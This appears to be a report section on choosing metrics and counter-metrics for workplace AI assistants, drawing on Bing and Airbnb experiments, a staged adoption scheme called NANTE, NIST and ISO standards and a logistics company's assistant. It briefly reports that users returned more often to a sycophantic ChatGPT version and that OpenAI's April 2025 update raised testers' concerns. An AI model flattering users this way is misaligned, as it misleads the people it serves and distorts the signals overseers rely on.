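An obvious success metric can improve when the product gets worse. *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, 2012) describes an experiment at Bing, Microsoft's search engine, in which a bug gave users very poor search results. Queries per user rose by more than 10% and advertising revenue per user by more than 30%, because people had to search again and the advertisements looked better by comparison. Microsoft's executives had long-term goals for Bing's share of all queries and its revenue per search, so the bug looked like a success on these measures.

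Kohavi and colleagues resolved the contradiction by splitting the number of queries into three parts:

queries per month = users per month × sessions per user × queries per session.

An experiment's design fixes the number of users in each group. Satisfied people come back, so more sessions per user is a good sign. More queries per session is usually a bad sign, although fewer can also mean that people have given up. Bing therefore made sessions per user a key part of its criterion.

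An employer can split its prompt count in the same way, since an employee who needs eight prompts to get one answer may be having trouble. But sessions per employee are a weaker sign of satisfaction than sessions per user on a search engine. Bing's users can switch to a competitor, while employees may return to the assistant because it is the only one they have or because their manager tracks their usage. Users were also reportedly more likely to return each day to the sycophantic version of ChatGPT.

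No criterion covers everything, so companies add counter-metrics. In another Bing experiment, the team put extra links in advertisements to raise revenue without making users less engaged. Revenue rose, but the page loaded more slowly and the user metrics got worse. The team then showed fewer advertisements per search to make room for the links. According to Kohavi and Longbotham, the revised design still earned tens of millions of dollars more a year, with no overall effect on users. If the team had used a weighted score instead of counter-metrics, it might have approved the original design.

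Counter-metrics can also protect one team's work from another's. InfoQ (2021) describes a system at Airbnb that aims to stop teams from launching changes that help their own metrics but hurt those of other teams. One of its checks compares the percentage drop in a metric with an "escalation threshold", and another looks for statistically significant declines. An employer could use such a system when the product team wants higher satisfaction and the help desk wants fewer repeat calls.

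It also helps to investigate results that look too good. Bing's system sends an alert when revenue rises suspiciously fast, because the usual cause is a fault such as double billing. One alert, however, was triggered by a real 12% increase from a new ad layout. For an internal assistant, a sudden drop in refusals deserves as much attention as a sudden rise.

Counter-metrics can reveal harm too late. A former Amazon employee who blogs as glinden (2012) recalls that pop-up advertisements won the company's tests because they raised revenue in the short term. The ads stayed on the site for months before staff could show that the ads were reducing customer happiness and revenue.

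Adding counter-metrics also increases the number of users a test needs. Spotify, the music-streaming company, notes that the main risk with a success metric is approving a useless change, while the main risk with a counter-metric is missing real harm. It therefore treats them differently in its statistics and needs a larger sample for each counter-metric it adds. Suppose a company requires statistical proof that a new version has not made any of five counter-metrics worse, and a harmless version has an 80% chance of passing each test. If the results are independent, it has only a 33% chance of passing all five. Raising that to 80% requires a pass rate of about 96% on each test, which takes nearly twice as many users. A company with a few thousand staff should probably choose two or three counter-metrics for the harms it fears most.

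The evidence is stronger for these methods than for hard limits, because counter-metrics in real experiments exposed problems that the main metric had missed. However, most of the people who reported these cases built or used the systems themselves, and the cases come from websites with far more users than any internal assistant has.

### Fixing the rules before the results

In the hypothetical choice between A and B, anyone who has seen the results can pick a weight that makes their favourite win. Agreeing on the weight and the limit beforehand prevents this. Spotify's *Risk-Aware Product Decisions in A/B Tests with Multiple Metrics* explains how the company builds its decision rule into the design of each experiment and chooses in advance how much risk of each kind of error to accept.

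There is good evidence that teams overrate their own ideas. Only about a third of the ideas Microsoft tested improved the metric they were meant to improve, and the share was lower for products like Bing that teams had refined for years. This makes it risky to let a team interpret its own results, but it is only indirect evidence that setting thresholds in advance leads to better launches. A fixed rule can also give the wrong result in a situation nobody foresaw, so a company can allow exceptions if the person who grants one gives a written reason before the launch.

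Testers may notice a problem that no threshold covers, which is why OpenAI promised after its April 2025 update to let concerns about behaviour block a launch. Giving every tester an absolute veto would go too far, since some will dislike any change. One workable rule lets any tester pause a launch for a few days, and someone outside the product team then has to decide whether it goes ahead. The evidence for this rule is thin. OpenAI's testers were right to be uneasy about the April update, but nobody has published how often such unease is mistaken. An employer could find out by recording every objection and checking six months later whether the tester was right.

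The person who measures harm should not earn a bonus for low figures, since that would reward looking less carefully. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's related model of job design, the employer does best by giving easily measured tasks to one worker and hard-to-measure tasks to another, then tying the first worker's rewards more closely to results. For an assistant, one group could improve the answers and have a satisfaction target, while a second group on fixed pay looks for harmful answers.

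This too is an argument from theory. In practice, separate evaluators know less about the product, and they may look for trivial faults to justify their jobs. Microsoft's experimentation group works separately in this way, and its members joke that they have to tell other teams "that their new baby is ugly". They can persuade those teams partly because they have randomised results to show them. Evaluators with only their own opinions would find it harder.

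Targets also need a review date. In *Metrics for Experimentation and the Overall Evaluation Criterion*, a later chapter of the same book, Kohavi, Tang and Xu say that finding a good criterion often takes several attempts. At MedTech, a scheduled review would have given somebody a reason to look at the query logs before the branches complained. The reviewer should check whether the metric still agrees with a direct measure of the outcome. If the metric's definition changes, the reviewer should calculate the old and new versions side by side for a few months so that the change does not look like progress. Reviews can do damage if the company raises every target that staff have met, because staff then learn not to exceed their targets.

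### NANTE, a proposal for measuring adoption in stages

Some of the trouble with usage targets comes from counting any use as adoption. Young, the consultant who proposed "adoption telemetry" in 2026, tries to do better with a scheme called NANTE, after its five stages. It sorts employees by what they do with the assistant:

| Stage | What puts an employee there |
|---|---|
| Notice | Has access but has not used the assistant |
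| Attempt | Has used it at least once |
| Navigate | Has used it in at least 3 different weeks |
| Transform | Has used it in at least 6 weeks, with 12 or more turns in at least 60% of sessions and success in at least 55% of tasks |
| Embed | Meets the Transform conditions and has used it in at least 90% of weeks since first trying it |

The aim is to find out where a group gets stuck and help them past that point. If many people never get past Notice, Young recommends making the tool more visible and checking that they have access. If they try it once and stop, they need to see what it can do for them in their own jobs.

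NANTE also gives each group a score out of 100, but Young's own tests show that the score is not enough by itself. In one simulated group of 167 employees, nearly everyone used the assistant regularly for short, mostly successful tasks. In another, people attempted longer tasks and failed at about two thirds of them. Both groups scored 49.9, although the first needs the assistant to fit better into its work and the second needs training or help with the tasks that fail. Young therefore reports the score only alongside the share of people at each stage and a set of warning signs.

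The scheme reports only on groups. Young argues that scoring individuals would turn it into surveillance and make the usage data less reliable. The scheme does not calculate an overall score for groups of fewer than 50 people or periods shorter than 60 days. This protection is sensible but depends on the employer's restraint, because the software has to assign each person to a stage before it can calculate the group's results. A manager with a group target can also pressure individuals without seeing their scores.

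Young's simulations show that software can calculate the stages and tell the invented groups apart. But Young acknowledges developing the groups and the thresholds together, so the tests show only that the scheme finds the problems it was built to find. Nobody has checked whether real employees in the Embed stage work any better than those in Navigate, so Young calls the results "structured hypotheses" for now.

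Young's use of sessions of 12 or more turns as a sign of complex work looks especially doubtful. Young acknowledges that struggling users also produce long sessions. The requirement for successful tasks removes people who mostly fail, but an employee who gets excellent answers in two or three turns can still never reach Transform, however much the assistant has changed their work. Data on task success may also be unavailable, since the usage reports for many bought assistants don't record it.

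Young also warns that NANTE would become a worse measure if an organisation used it as a target. Staff could hold long, unnecessary conversations, although doing this for weeks while also completing tasks would take more effort than greeting the assistant each morning. For now, the scheme is best used to decide which teams to talk to.

### What NIST and ISO ask for

In 2023 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its AI Risk Management Framework, which is voluntary and widely used. In the section on measurement, NIST asks organisations to start with their most significant risks and to document any that they cannot or will not measure. It also asks them to check regularly whether their metrics are still appropriate, and to involve independent assessors or internal experts who were not front-line developers of the system. NIST lets each organisation decide how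 much risk is acceptable.

ISO/IEC 42001, also from 2023, is an international standard for managing AI within an organisation, and companies can seek certification under it. It requires them to decide what to monitor, how and when, carry out internal audits, and have senior management review the results. It does not prescribe particular metrics or limits for an assistant. Both documents rest on expert consensus, and neither is evidence that organisations that follow it choose better metrics than others.

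*TVS Sidekick* (Reyero Lobo, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) describes an assistant that the British business of TVS Supply Chain Solutions, a logistics company, built to answer questions from its own documents and code. As an early step in preparing for ISO/IEC 42001, the company compared the standard with its existing management systems and found that it needed to work on AI risks, monitoring and continuous improvement.

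Its monitoring system counts messages and unique users, and calculates the average response time and number of messages per session. It recorded more than 500 prompts in March and April 2025, and more than 250 in May and June. Reyero Lobo and colleagues describe this as continued use, but use appears to have fallen by about half. None of the metrics could show whether this was because the answers were poor, the novelty had worn off, or people had found what they needed.

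The company learned more from interviews with 24 members of its IT department than from the usage figures. Sixteen praised the assistant for finding information in company documents. Thirteen said its answers lacked technical detail, a complaint that came mainly from developers and gave the company something specific to fix. However, the interviews covered only that department and took place in March and April, before the apparent decline.

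The system also breaks usage down by individual, which Young's scheme would not allow. Reyero Lobo and colleagues report that the heaviest users sent between 46 and 253 queries, while occasional users averaged fewer than 20. This breakdown could help the company find people to interview, but it could easily become a ranking.

Reyero Lobo and colleagues present the usage figures as a starting point and mention reports of quality or safety incidents and automated evaluation of answers as possible additions. When they wrote, the company was still setting up its monitoring under the standard. The indicators they list did not include answer accuracy or any limit on harmful answers.
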